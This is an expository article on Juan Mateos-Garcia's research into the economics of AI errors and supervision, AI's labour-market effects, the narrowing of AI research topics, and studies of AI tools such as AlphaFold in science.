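# Juan Mateos-Garcia on AI, science and the economy

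## His career and his account of how AI affects the economy

Juan Mateos-Garcia is an economist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through the economy and scientific research. He took a master's degree in science and technology policy at the University of Sussex and held research posts at two innovation research centres, SPRU at Sussex and CENTRIM at the University of Brighton. He then joined Nesta, the UK innovation foundation, where he led a team that mapped new technologies and industries using research papers, job adverts, start-up directories and other data outside official statistics. In *Using big data to understand ecosystems and policy impacts*, Mateos-Garcia (2019) told a Berlin summit that this work was needed because policymakers had no measure of emerging technologies and no record of the connections between the people and organisations developing them.

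He now works as an "impact data analyst" at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to Kellogg's *AI in Science* (2025), the notice for a talk he gave at Northwestern University's business school, his job is to track the adoption and impact of AI for strategy, communications and policy. His employer therefore has a stake in the questions he studies, which was not the case when he wrote his first economic essays on AI, as sole author, at Nesta.

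Those essays build on older ideas about technology and growth. One is the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which most of the economy uses and which prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Some economists consider AI a general-purpose technology because it lowers the cost of prediction, and almost every sector has something to predict. In *The Economics of AI Today*, a 2020 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, Mateos-Garcia gives the example of Amazon's recommendation engine, which creates a different version of the shop for every visitor, a task no workforce could do.

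Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern proposed that AI is also an invention of a method of invention, a tool that makes further discoveries easier. A better way of making goods raises output as it spreads and then stops adding to growth, but a better way of making discoveries could raise the growth rate for a long time. That longer-lasting effect matters more if ideas are getting harder to find, as Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors argued in a 2020 paper. They calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

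Mateos-Garcia and his Nesta colleagues looked for signs of such an invention in computer science papers. They found that AI was spreading into many subfields and drawing citations in them, fastest in areas with big datasets such as computer vision. He concluded that AI was at least an invention in the methods of computing.

### What mistakes cost

Mateos-Garcia started with the predictions that algorithms get wrong. In *To err is algorithm* (2017), an essay for Nesta, he argues that algorithms will make errors even on routine tasks with unbiased data, and that organisations have to weigh those errors against the good decisions that algorithms make possible. He modelled his argument on a 1985 paper about human error by Raj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, which found that hierarchies tend to reject more good projects and flat organisations tend to accept more bad ones.

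He imagines an online video company that uses an algorithm to match adverts with videos. The algorithm decides correctly with probability *a*, its accuracy. A correct decision earns a reward *r* and a wrong one costs a penalty *p*, so the expected value of one decision is

E = ar − (1 − a)p

which is positive when

a/(1 − a) > p/r.

In other words, the odds of being right have to be higher than the ratio of penalty to reward. In an invented case of 10,000 decisions, a company gains 1 for each right decision and loses 10 for each wrong one. At 95% accuracy, the algorithm gets 9,500 right and 500 wrong, for a net gain of 4,500. At 90%, it gets 9,000 right and 1,000 wrong, for a net loss of 1,000, so the company would be better off without it. The break-even accuracy is just under 91%.

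The company can also pay people to catch the errors. Mateos-Garcia writes *k* for the probability that a supervisor checks any given decision and *cs(k)* for the cost of that much checking. Each error caught turns a penalty into a reward, a swing of r + p, so supervision pays when

(r + p)(1 − a)k > cs(k).

(The equation before this one is misprinted in the reprint, with *k* instead of 1 − *k*, but the condition itself is right.) Checking is most useful when the algorithm is poor or the stakes are high, and low-stakes decisions such as television recommendations don't need it.

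As an algorithm makes more decisions, it becomes harder to keep accurate and more expensive to run. It learns from experience, but it also encounters more unusual cases, and people have more reason to game a popular system. Mateos-Garcia's guess, which he labels a prior, is that these problems eventually outweigh the gains from learning. One improvement by a data scientist applies to millions of decisions, but supervisors check decisions one at a time, so they come to account for most of the wage bill. He pointed to Facebook, which had just announced 3,000 new moderators, almost a fifth of its workforce at the time.

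Suppose, in the invented case, that doubling the volume to 20,000 decisions lowers accuracy from 95% to 92%. The average decision still makes money, but the total gain falls from 4,500 to 2,400, so the company would have done better to stop expanding earlier. Mateos-Garcia (2017) gives the same reasons in *To Err is Algorithm*, the formal paper he posted that October, for why the optimal amount of algorithmic decision-making may be less than the maximum.

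### Do better models weaken the argument?

The answer is yes for a fixed task. The table extends the same invented case, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. Its last column shows the most a company should pay to have one decision checked, which is (r + p)(1 − a).

| Accuracy | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Net gain without checking | Value of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1.10 |
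| 95% | 500 | 4,500 | 0.55 |
| 99% | 100 | 8,900 | 0.11 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 9,890 | 0.011 |

At 99.9% accuracy, almost no human check is worth its cost, and a rational firm dismisses the supervisors. But Mateos-Garcia expected organisations to try unproven algorithms where mistakes cost little and move them into riskier work as they improved. If the penalty for a mistake rises from 10 to 1,000, an algorithm that is right 99.9% of the time loses money again, though only just, and a check is worth about 1. Supervisors who were no longer needed on the old task are therefore worth employing on the riskier one. Greater accuracy also makes their work harder, since a checker who used to find an error in every 20 decisions now has to read 1,000 to find one.

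He also argued for keeping people involved even where the penalty for errors looks small, because an organisation may not know its own penalty, *p*. YouTube's algorithm placed adverts beside hate videos for some time before the brands noticed, and the penalty then came all at once. Other harms, such as the spread of false news, fall on people outside the firm. An organisation that uses too low an estimate of the penalty in the formula will stop checking too soon.

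The model is easier to challenge on the cost of checking. It assumes that supervisors never err, which Mateos-Garcia himself calls a very strong assumption, and that they check at random. If a system could flag the cases it was unsure of, a small staff would catch most of the errors. If software could do the checking, supervision would scale as cheaply as the algorithm, and neither side would clearly lose the race he describes between data scientists and supervisors. The argument therefore holds best where checking still takes a person's time. A 2026 study of scientists' use of AI set out to measure how much time checking takes.

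### From one firm to the whole economy

The following year he extended the argument beyond the single firm. He begins his summary of that work, Nesta's *The Complex Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, by complaining that other economists argued over how fast AI would transform the economy and how many jobs it would destroy, but took for granted that AI would work.

Nobody in an organisation knows in advance how to get value from a fallible AI system, so firms have to experiment. Rivals can copy the lessons of an experiment without paying for it, which discourages firms from experimenting or leads them to keep their experiments secret. Mateos-Garcia expected optimistic industries such as advertising to adopt AI quickly, and health and government, where mistakes are more serious, to adopt it more slowly. The seller of an AI system usually knows more about its faults than the buyer does.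 Buyers who cannot tell good systems from bad may leave the market or build their systems in-house, which favours large firms.

Consumers face what he calls the "automator's dilemma". Each person gains from a cheap service that relies on heavy automation elsewhere, such as a ride-hailing app, and bears little of the harm to its drivers. When everyone chooses this way, society can end up with more automation than anyone wanted. Today's technical choices may also be hard to reverse.

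To address these problems, he proposes publicly shared trials of what works, legal requirements for transparency, support for the people who lose out, and deliberate variety in the kinds of AI being developed. He doesn't estimate in the essay how large the effects of the mechanisms he describes are, so it is hard to tell whether the automator's dilemma is a large problem or a small one.

### Jobs

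Mateos-Garcia has never expected mass unemployment from AI. *The Economics of AI Today* sets out Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task-based model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks and traces four effects of AI on the demand for workers. AI can displace people from a task, but it can also make their remaining tasks more valuable, give them more capital to work with, or create new tasks, such as labelling data. The net effect can be negative, and the most likely cause is a mediocre system, productive enough to replace workers but not enough to raise demand for anyone else. His work on errors is relevant here because mistakes and the cost of catching them are part of what makes a system mediocre. He concluded that jobs would "evolve and adapt" rather than vanish.

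He returned to the subject as second of six authors of a chapter on economic impact in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Griffin, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues found no major harm so far to the overall demand for labour. They cited a survey of almost 100 finance and manufacturing organisations that had adopted AI, nearly 80% of which reported no change in the number of jobs. They said this might only mean that most AI had not yet been very transformative.

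They were bolder about programmers, saying that even if AI came to write 80% or 90% of new code, they had reasons "to be confident" that demand for human programmers would stay robust: the economy still had much to digitise, programmers adapt quickly, new languages leave AI short of training data, and somebody has to make sure the code is secure and lawful. Later evidence suggests that robust demand overall may not extend to beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, while employment among their more experienced colleagues had held steady.

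In a social media post of 26 February 2025 recommending a new study, Mateos-Garcia (2025) summed up his view as "what exposure taketh away, complementarities and productivity giveth." *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) used CVs to find the employees who built AI applications at each firm between 2010 and 2023, and language models to extract what those applications did. It then measured how closely each application resembled the tasks in each occupation. Because firms that adopt AI differ from firms that don't, the study isolated the adoption that came from a firm's usual universities starting to produce more AI graduates, which is close to chance.

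The figures in their September 2025 revision support both halves of the quotation. When the average exposure of an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, its share of employment within the firm fell by about 14.5% over five years. When the concentration of exposure in a few tasks rose by one standard deviation, the share rose by about 7.5%, because workers moved their effort to the tasks AI could not do. Firms that adopted AI also grew and hired. Even with these gains included, the worst-hit occupations, in business, finance and engineering, lost nearly 2% of their employment share over five years.

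The offsetting gain for workers depends on AI automating only some of their tasks. A tool that files expense reports frees an accountant for other work, but a system that can do most of an accountant's tasks leaves little other work to move to. The data end in 2023, so they mostly predate generative AI, which can do far more of the tasks in a typical office job. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to keep operating, but that doesn't show which will be stronger.

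Aggregate figures so far show little effect from AI. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found sizeable productivity gains that vary with the setting, and judged the effect on employment unresolved. In July 2026 the economist Jed Kolko explained on EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* why AI had had little visible effect on labour markets.

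### Better evidence as a policy

According to the 2024 chapter, nobody has a clear picture of how many AI assistants are in use, or in which sectors. Mateos-Garcia had already made a broader version of this point at Nesta. In *Better intelligence about artificial intelligence*, around 2020, he wrote that governments face Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time they know enough about a technology to steer it, it is usually too late. Some think-tanks concluded that the state should stand back, but he recommended gathering better evidence. He called this a "no-regret" step because governments need evidence both to decide where to intervene and to monitor a market they leave alone.

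Counts of papers and patents measure how much AI research a country does, but not which techniques it uses, who takes part, how far companies dominate, which regions gain, or whether national priorities shape the work. His team's analysis of AI papers showed that a simple count understated China's lead over the European Union, because it gave full weight to papers using older techniques far from the frontier. Another of their studies found that women made up 12% of authors on AI papers, a share that had barely improved since the 1990s.

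He wanted a coordinated programme with common definitions of AI, open-source tools to update the figures close to real time, and research questions based on policymakers' needs. Calling this "no-regret" is a little generous, because data of this kind come mainly from what people publish. They miss work that companies keep to themselves, and a government that trusted them too much could base its policy on a skewed picture. Mateos-Garcia had listed bias among the risks of such methods in Berlin. That risk is a reason to collect several kinds of evidence rather than to collect less. The first gap on his own list was whether funding was crowding into deep learning, the dominant technique, at the expense of alternatives. He and his colleagues took up the related question of variety in a 2020 study of AI research topics.

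## Whether AI research has narrowed, and why that would matter

Most AI advances since 2012 have relied on deep learning, which trains networks of artificial neurons to find patterns in large datasets. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) asked whether researchers had settled on it too early and neglected methods that society might later need.

They took the worry from economists who study the direction of technological change. There is usually more than one way to build something (a car can run on petrol or a battery), and the design that wins is not always the best one. A design with a small early lead attracts users, then suppliers, tools and trained workers, which all make it more attractive to the next user. Eventually a better rival can't catch up, which economists call lock-in.

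The early lead can be a matter of luck. Many of the ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they were of little practical use until the 2010s, when large datasets became available, as did suitable chips in the form of graphics processors developed for video games. With different hardware, another approach to AI might have won. Competition then strengthens the leading method, because a team racing to get the best score on a standard test will improve that method rather than spend years on one that may never overtake it, even if everyone would benefit from somebody trying.

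The largest companies have a further reason to prefer deep learning, because they already own the data and computing power it needs. It also suits their products, such as search engines, which have plenty of data and can tolerate mistakes. A hospital often has less data and may need a system that can explain its decisions, and mistakes there do more harm, as Mateos-Garcia stressed in earlier essays.

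The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay that restates the study for policymakers, gives three reasons to keep researching alternatives to deep learning. New inventions often combine old ideas, as when DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo joined deep learning to an older search method. Some sectors need systems that work with little data. And if deep learning turns out to have a serious flaw, society will want a replacement. Deep learning itself depends on backpropagation, an algorithm that had few practical uses for decades.

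### How the study measured diversity

Mateos-Garcia and his co-authors downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before peer review. About 89,000 of them were in four categories for AI and machine learning. To find AI papers filed elsewhere, such as under computer vision, they picked the 20 most distinctive terms in each category and added terms that appear in similar contexts. They then searched for papers outside the category that used those terms unusually often, which brought the total to about 115,000.

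Next they extracted topics from the abstracts, using an algorithm that linked words occurring in the same abstracts and divided the resulting network into clusters, or topics. They discarded 193 of the 750 topics it found, mostly collections of stock academic words. Each paper received a mix of topics. They used two other databases to identify the authors' institutions and whether each was a company, a university or something else.

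The thematic diversity of a body of research depends on how many topics it covers, how evenly the work is spread over them, and how different they are from one another. The study used three measures:

- **Balance** looks only at how evenly the work is spread.
- **Weitzman diversity** arranges the topics in a tree, with similar topics on nearby branches, and adds up the distances. It ignores how much work each topic attracts.
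- **Rao-Stirling diversity** combines the spread of work with the distance between topics.

The Rao-Stirling formula is

D = Σ dᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the shares of research on topics *i* and *j*, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over every pair of different topics. Topics are far apart if they rarely occur in the same papers.

Suppose a field has two topics at a distance of 0.8, each with half the research. The pair contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, and counting it in both orders gives a diversity of 0.40. If the split is 90/10, each order contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072, and diversity falls to 0.144. The field has lost almost two-thirds of its diversity although neither topic has disappeared. The Weitzman measure would not change. Diversity can also fall while the shares stay the same. If the two topics grow more alike and the distance halves to 0.4, an even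 split gives a diversity of only 0.20.

### What it found

AI research became more diverse after 2012 on two measures, balance and Rao-Stirling, as deep learning spread to new uses. Both measures levelled off from about 2017 and perhaps fell slightly. The Weitzman measure rose and levelled off earlier. Calculating each measure in three ways gave broadly the same picture.

A plateau is weaker than a narrowing, but it came while the field was growing very fast. About 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018, and one might have expected so much new work to cover a wider range of topics. The share of research going to the most popular topics fell until about 2017, then stabilised and later began to rise. Topics also moved closer together. In a network linking topics that appear in the same papers, the average path between two topics shortened from 5.8 steps in 2013–2016 to 5.2 in 2019–2020.

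The evidence for an actual decline in diversity depends on the measure. The authors followed 118 organisations with at least 100 AI papers each from 2018 to 2020. After adjusting for how much each one published, they found that diversity fell over time by balance and Rao-Stirling but rose by Weitzman. They gave more weight to the fall because Weitzman diversity counts topics that may have too few researchers to survive. That reason is sensible, but the evidence for the fall is weak. None of the six Rao-Stirling estimates, and only two of the six for balance, are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

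Companies accounted for about 10% of institutions' appearances on AI papers, ten times their share in the rest of arXiv. The 15 most active companies took part in almost a fifth of AI papers in early 2020. Google ranked first, in a count that included DeepMind, where Mateos-Garcia now works.

Among papers published after 2015, those involving companies were less diverse on every version of every measure. Small collections of papers tend to be less diverse than large ones, so the authors drew random samples of 1,000 papers from each group 30 times, and the gap remained. Companies concentrated on subjects such as recommendation systems, advertising and faster computation, while universities did relatively more work on medical scans, patient care, epidemics, and law and ethics.

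The gap is less clear when each organisation counts separately. Companies were narrower on two of the three versions of balance and one of the three versions of Rao-Stirling, and no different on Weitzman. Also adjusting for fixed differences between organisations reversed the results for balance and Rao-Stirling and made companies look broader. That test is a poor guide to companies in general, because organisations hardly ever turn from universities into companies. But the OECD essay reports that companies were narrower after an adjustment of this kind. The paper was revised until January 2022, which may explain the conflict.

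A few large technology firms, including Google and Microsoft, accounted for much of the result. Some of the most prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, also had narrow research profiles for their size, while smaller universities in other countries tended to have more varied ones. Part of the divide is therefore between the leading companies and universities and all other institutions.

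Klinger and colleagues also found that company research was cited more, even after they allowed for its topic. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank describes a similar result from an analysis of 60 years of publications, in which companies overtook universities as the hubs of AI research. Klinger and colleagues made no claim about cause. Company research may be cited more because companies steer the field, or because they hire better researchers or publicise their work more.

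### Researchers who moved to industry

Companies could shape the field by hiring its researchers. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), which Mateos-Garcia co-wrote, used the affiliations listed on papers to follow the careers of 60,701 AI researchers between 2000 and 2020. About 89% stayed in universities and other non-company institutions, 3% were always in industry, and 8% moved from academia to industry. Some researchers moved the other way, but companies gained more than they lost. A quarter of the job moves by researchers at the five highest-ranked institutions were into industry.

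Deep learning researchers moved to companies at a rate about 76% higher than other academics with the same seniority, gender and field, according to the paper's coefficients. The difference fell to about 19% when the comparison also accounted for citations, output and professional connections. Highly cited researchers were also more likely to leave, so companies seem to have recruited for reputation as well as technical skill.

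The authors matched each researcher who moved with a similar one who stayed. After moving, researchers rose about five percentage points in the citation rankings relative to their matches. In a fuller model, the initial gain was eight points and shrank by about 0.7 points a year, disappearing after roughly a decade. The authors interpret the decline as a sign that knowledge was becoming private. But the researchers who moved stayed ahead of their matches for that decade, so moving hardly reduced their influence, at least as measured by citations.

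The stronger concern is that companies may restrict what their researchers work on and publish. The paper opens with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. The citation data can't show how common such disputes are. The authors did not test whether researchers changed topics after they moved, leaving that for future work.

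### What has happened since 2020

Those results describe the field before large language models (LLMs) reorganised it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, classified 80,814 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year concerned language models. In 2025, 3,720 out of 19,800 did, or almost 19%. Language models also spread into computer vision, whose main conference had no papers on LLMs before 2020.

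In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that AI research is "broadening, not converging". They used an LLM to label the topics of 13,388 papers that had attracted attention on the website Hugging Face between May 2023 and April 2026. Entropy, one of the 2020 study's measures of balance, stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally popular topics.

A flat line is evidence of stability rather than broadening, and this one starts after the jump in language-model research had begun. The sample covers only 2–3% of arXiv, and readers choose the papers by voting, so it reflects their interests as well as what researchers do. The LLM could also make up its own topic labels, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as two topics. After the authors merged such labels, five topics covered 56% of the papers, all of them largely within the deep learning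 tradition.

Two other recent studies offer some evidence of concentration. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI research into 150 topics and suggests that the growing dominance of deep learning has overshadowed the others. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI, while the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics barely changed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) addresses the separate worry that AI tools narrow science as a whole. On balance, the newer evidence suggests that AI research has become more concentrated since 2022, though the conference counts are better evidence of this than any overall index.

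The finding about companies has held up better. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) used a different database and set of topics, and found academic research more diverse than industrial research in every field of AI it examined. Papers with at least one industry author also combined topics in more conventional ways.

Industry's share of research depends on the measure. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists earlier estimates, including a 2024 dataset from Färber and Tampakis with 72,000 purely academic papers, 3,800 joint ones and 1,500 from companies alone. Companies took part in about 7% of these papers. Another study it lists found that industry teams produced more of the leading models, and that their papers were more likely to be highly cited and disruptive. Companies can therefore have a large influence on the field with a small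 share of its papers, and narrow research can still be original.

### The case for funding alternatives

Klinger and colleagues said they knew too little about the causes to recommend particular policies with confidence, but they listed options. Governments could give universities enough computing power to work independently of companies, reduce the pressure to publish first, and fund methods that are out of fashion. They could also pay for AI in neglected areas and support new benchmarks that reward the strengths of other designs. The 2021 paper adds that public institutions probably should not copy the industry's software and cloud computing. It suggests they study fairness, security and access, and explore methods that need less data.

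Other proposals would change what companies want to build. Regulators could penalise algorithmic failures, tax the environmental costs of AI and restrict heavy use of personal data. In terms of Mateos-Garcia's 2017 model, a fine for failures raises the penalty the firm itself pays for a mistake, which makes a more reliable method worth developing.

The authors saw three obstacles. Governments want quick economic results and fear losing a race with other countries, so they too have reason to back the leading technology. Officials find it hard to tell a promising neglected idea from a bad one, and researchers seeking funding have an incentive to oversell their ideas. Public research budgets are also small compared with those of the technology companies.

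A more basic objection, acknowledged in the OECD essay, is that concentration may be efficient because it keeps researchers out of dead ends. Machine translation was once a major topic at the ACL, the main conference on language processing, with 64 papers in 2019. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on it had been flat since 2022, while work on LLMs grew rapidly. If general models now do much of what specialised translation systems did, research has become less varied without any loss in the ability to translate.

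The essay accepted that a single design might one day serve every purpose, but judged this "far away". It is much closer now that the same family of models handles text, images and mathematical reasoning, which weakens the argument that neglected sectors need their own techniques. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, also complicates the case against companies, which in 2020 favoured the topic more than universities did. In 2025 it became central to improving LLMs' reasoning, a good example of progress by combining ideas.

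These objections don't defeat the case for keeping alternatives to deep learning going as insurance against an undiscovered flaw, but nobody in this debate has estimated what that insurance would cost. The authors suggested finding the minimum level of activity below which a line of research dies out. That would be more useful to a funder than a diversity index, because an alternative needs enough people to keep going, not an equal share of the field. At the five conferences, papers on subjects other than language models rose from about 8,400 in 2022 to 16,100 in 2025, even as their share fell. Many of those papers also use deep learning, so the total doesn't show how many people still work on alternatives.

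## How AI could speed up science, and what governments should do

The 2020 study looked at what AI researchers work on, and at Google DeepMind, Mateos-Garcia turned to what other scientists can do with AI. In *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), Conor Griffin, Don Wallace, Mateos-Garcia, Hanna Schieve and Pushmeet Kohli argue that AI can speed up discovery and suggest how governments could help. They drew on more than two dozen interviews with experts from DeepMind's science projects and elsewhere, and they acknowledge that the essay reflects the company's point of view.

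They argue that science has grown too large and complex for its older methods. The US scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold in half a century, but progress has slowed. New scientists have to master a growing literature, and experiments have become more elaborate. Deep learning handles scale and complexity well, so the authors expect it to shorten the time discoveries take.

This diagnosis is incomplete by their own account, because later in the essay they also blame a homogeneous scientific workforce and the pressure to publish, which pushes researchers towards safe topics. AI doesn't remove either cause, and it could add to the pressure to publish by making papers quicker to write.

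### Five opportunities, and the case of AlphaFold

The authors see five opportunities for AI: helping scientists absorb and communicate knowledge, producing and labelling data, simulating and guiding experiments, modelling complex systems such as the weather, and searching huge numbers of possible solutions. A protein 400 amino acids long, for example, has 20⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to test.

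Their best example is protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists can find the shape by X-ray crystallography, in which they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and infer the shape from the resulting pattern. This can take years and cost about $100,000. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and its database offers 200 million predictions for free. That many experiments would cost about $20 trillion, although nobody would have paid for most of them.

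In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who thank Mateos-Garcia for his comments, examined what scientists did with the predictions. About 8% of the proteins in their data already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out in July 2021, so the predictions added little for those proteins. Hill and Stein compared research on them with research on the rest from 2017 to 2024. After the release, papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on the solved ones, and the relative increase reached 35 to 40% by 2024.

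Those gains start from a low base, because solved proteins had attracted at least nine times as many papers each. They are also relative, so they show that attention shifted towards neglected proteins but not that biologists did more research in total.

Experiments to determine protein structures did not decline after AlphaFold's release. Biologists usually interpret X-ray data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein, and AlphaFold gave them a starting point where no similar structure existed. But in early drug research, Hill and Stein found no increase in published tests of possible drugs on proteins with newly predicted structures in the first three years, though the estimate is noisy and companies often keep such tests private. The lack of structures may have been one bottleneck among several, and more basic biology may be needed before these proteins become useful drug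 targets.

Another analysis (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025) found that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2. Patents were 23 to 34% more likely to cite work that built on it, but other frontier methods had a similar advantage. Google DeepMind (2025) summarised the patent result by comparing AlphaFold with typical work in structural biology, which makes AlphaFold look more exceptional.

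### Nine ingredients

The authors organise the lessons from their interviews into an "AI for Science production function" with nine ingredients: problem selection, evaluation, computing power, data, organisational design, interdisciplinary work, adoption, partnerships, and safety and responsibility. In economics, a production function is an equation that shows how much output a given set of inputs will produce. Theirs, which they call a toy model, is a list of inputs with no estimated equation, so a funder can't use it to decide whether to spend the next million pounds on data or computers. Most of the examples are successes, so readers can't tell whether failed projects had the same ingredients.

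**Problem selection.** DeepMind looks for what its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, calls "root node problems", whose solution would open up new branches of research. A problem suits AI if it has a vast number of possible answers, plenty of data and a clear measure of success. It must also be easy enough to yield intermediate results, so the team can tell whether it is making progress. Timing also matters. DeepMind had too little real data for its work on controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, which became feasible when its Swiss partners built a fast, accurate simulator and a suitable learning algorithm appeared.

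**Evaluation.** A model can score well without being useful, and the authors give an example from weather forecasting known as the "double penalty". Suppose a storm drops 10 mm of rain on one square of a ten-square map. A forecast that gets the amount right but puts the storm one square away is wrong twice, with too much rain in one square and too little in the other. If the score is the sum of squared errors, where lower is better, that forecast gets 100 + 100 = 200. A vague forecast of 1 mm everywhere gets a better score, 81 + 9 = 90, even though it doesn't show a storm.

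DeepMind's team first tested the model on a few variables, then on more than 1,300 measures, and then on practical tasks such as predicting a cyclone's path. The authors hold up CASP as an example for a whole field. It is a competition that has tested protein predictions against unreleased experimental structures every two years since 1994. Keeping the answers secret matters because published test questions can end up in a model's training data.

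**Data.** AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures. The archive's quality is high because journals require authors to deposit their structures there and professional curators set standards. Many geneticists also have to deposit their raw data, but standards vary so much that others often need to reprocess it. Governments can commission some datasets, but many of the most useful ones came from small teams that no planner would have expected to be important.

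DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, built a searchable database of predicted structures for biologists who couldn't run the code themselves. By late 2024, more than 2 million people in over 190 countries had used the database. Each prediction comes with confidence scores, but these can mislead. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly a tenth of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place.

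Another risk of relying on a company for scientific tools is that its priorities may change. DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, this may matter less than it seems, because outside researchers had already reproduced and extended much of the work.

### Creativity and the range of topics

Some scientists fear that AI will make research less original. Models learn the regular patterns in their data, whereas scientists often make discoveries by pursuing a result that doesn't fit. Thousands of people asking the same LLM for ideas may get similar answers, and researchers may crowd into the problems that suit AI.

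The authors reply that funders can keep supporting research without AI, that scientists can tune models to suggest more personal ideas, and that AI can be creative itself, as when AlphaGo played a move that stunned expert Go players. Only the first reply addresses crowding, because AI could help each scientist have better ideas while scientists as a group explored a narrower range of topics.

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans looked for this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They trained a language model to pick out papers that used AI from 41.3 million published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. The model identified 310,957, and experts' labels for a sample largely matched its own. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations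 and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

The researchers measured the range of topics using software that places papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space. They drew random batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less area than the others. Papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working around one popular result without building on each other's work.

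The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause, and their results for generative AI are preliminary. But they found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and had little to do with a topic's funding or earlier impact, so the availability of data is a likely reason for the crowding. If so, collecting data in neglected areas, which the 2024 essay recommends for other reasons, would address the worry about creativity better than more inventive models would.

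Studies of AlphaFold disagree about whether it narrowed experimental work. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (2026), Myra Mohnen and Joshua Gans followed 530,495 proteins and compared those with more high-confidence AlphaFold predictions to those with fewer. For a fully covered protein, new experimental structures rose by 41%, and follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise, and structures with new kinds of fold became less common. Mohnen and Gans worry about a feedback loop, since future models will be trained on the results of current experiments.

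Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They found, across 245,396 experimental structures, that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out, and that the change was concentrated in studies that cited it. Hill and Stein describe a third study, in which Qian found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts very well. Hill and Stein saw little sign of this shift in their own data for the whole field.

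The studies conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Sun and colleagues follow a trend across the field, which other changes since 2021 could also have affected, while Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another over the same years. Mohnen and Gans's design is more convincing on experiments. The studies agree more about the biology that uses structures. Hill and Stein, like Sun and colleagues, found more papers on proteins or genes that had previously lacked a structure. AlphaFold may therefore have drawn experiments towards familiar proteins while helping other biologists to study unfamiliar ones.

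### Reliability, understanding and other risks

The worry about reliability is that LLMs invent facts and citations, that AI researchers choose tests that make their results look good, and that easily generated text will flood journals with poor papers. The authors point out that science already suffers from fraud, statistical errors and unpublished negative results. They expect AI to help by detecting manipulated images, standardising routine work and checking other models' output.

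Those uses are plausible, but they help only if checking improves as fast as production. In Mateos-Garcia's 2017 model, supervision became more expensive as the number of decisions rose, and the same could happen to checking as the number of scientific claims rises. The authors corrected the essay itself in May 2025, removing a reference to a discredited study of AI in materials science. They said they had missed the warning signs and called it a reminder to be "appropriately skeptical with big claims".

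One concern is that a model may predict how a protein folds without explaining why. The paper argues that scientists can sometimes extract explanations from a model. For example, DeepMind researchers identified unfamiliar strategies in the company's chess program, AlphaZero, and taught them to human experts. Predictions can also lead to understanding indirectly. One group searched AlphaFold's structures and found an ancient member of a family of proteins useful for editing RNA, which challenged earlier ideas about how the family evolved.

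Later research gave this reply better support. Mohnen and Gans found that the types of experiment that increased most after AlphaFold were those showing how proteins change shape and bind to other molecules. With the basic shape available free, biologists put more effort into studying how proteins work. This depended on laboratories continuing to experiment, so a field that stopped once it had good predictions might not benefit in the same way.

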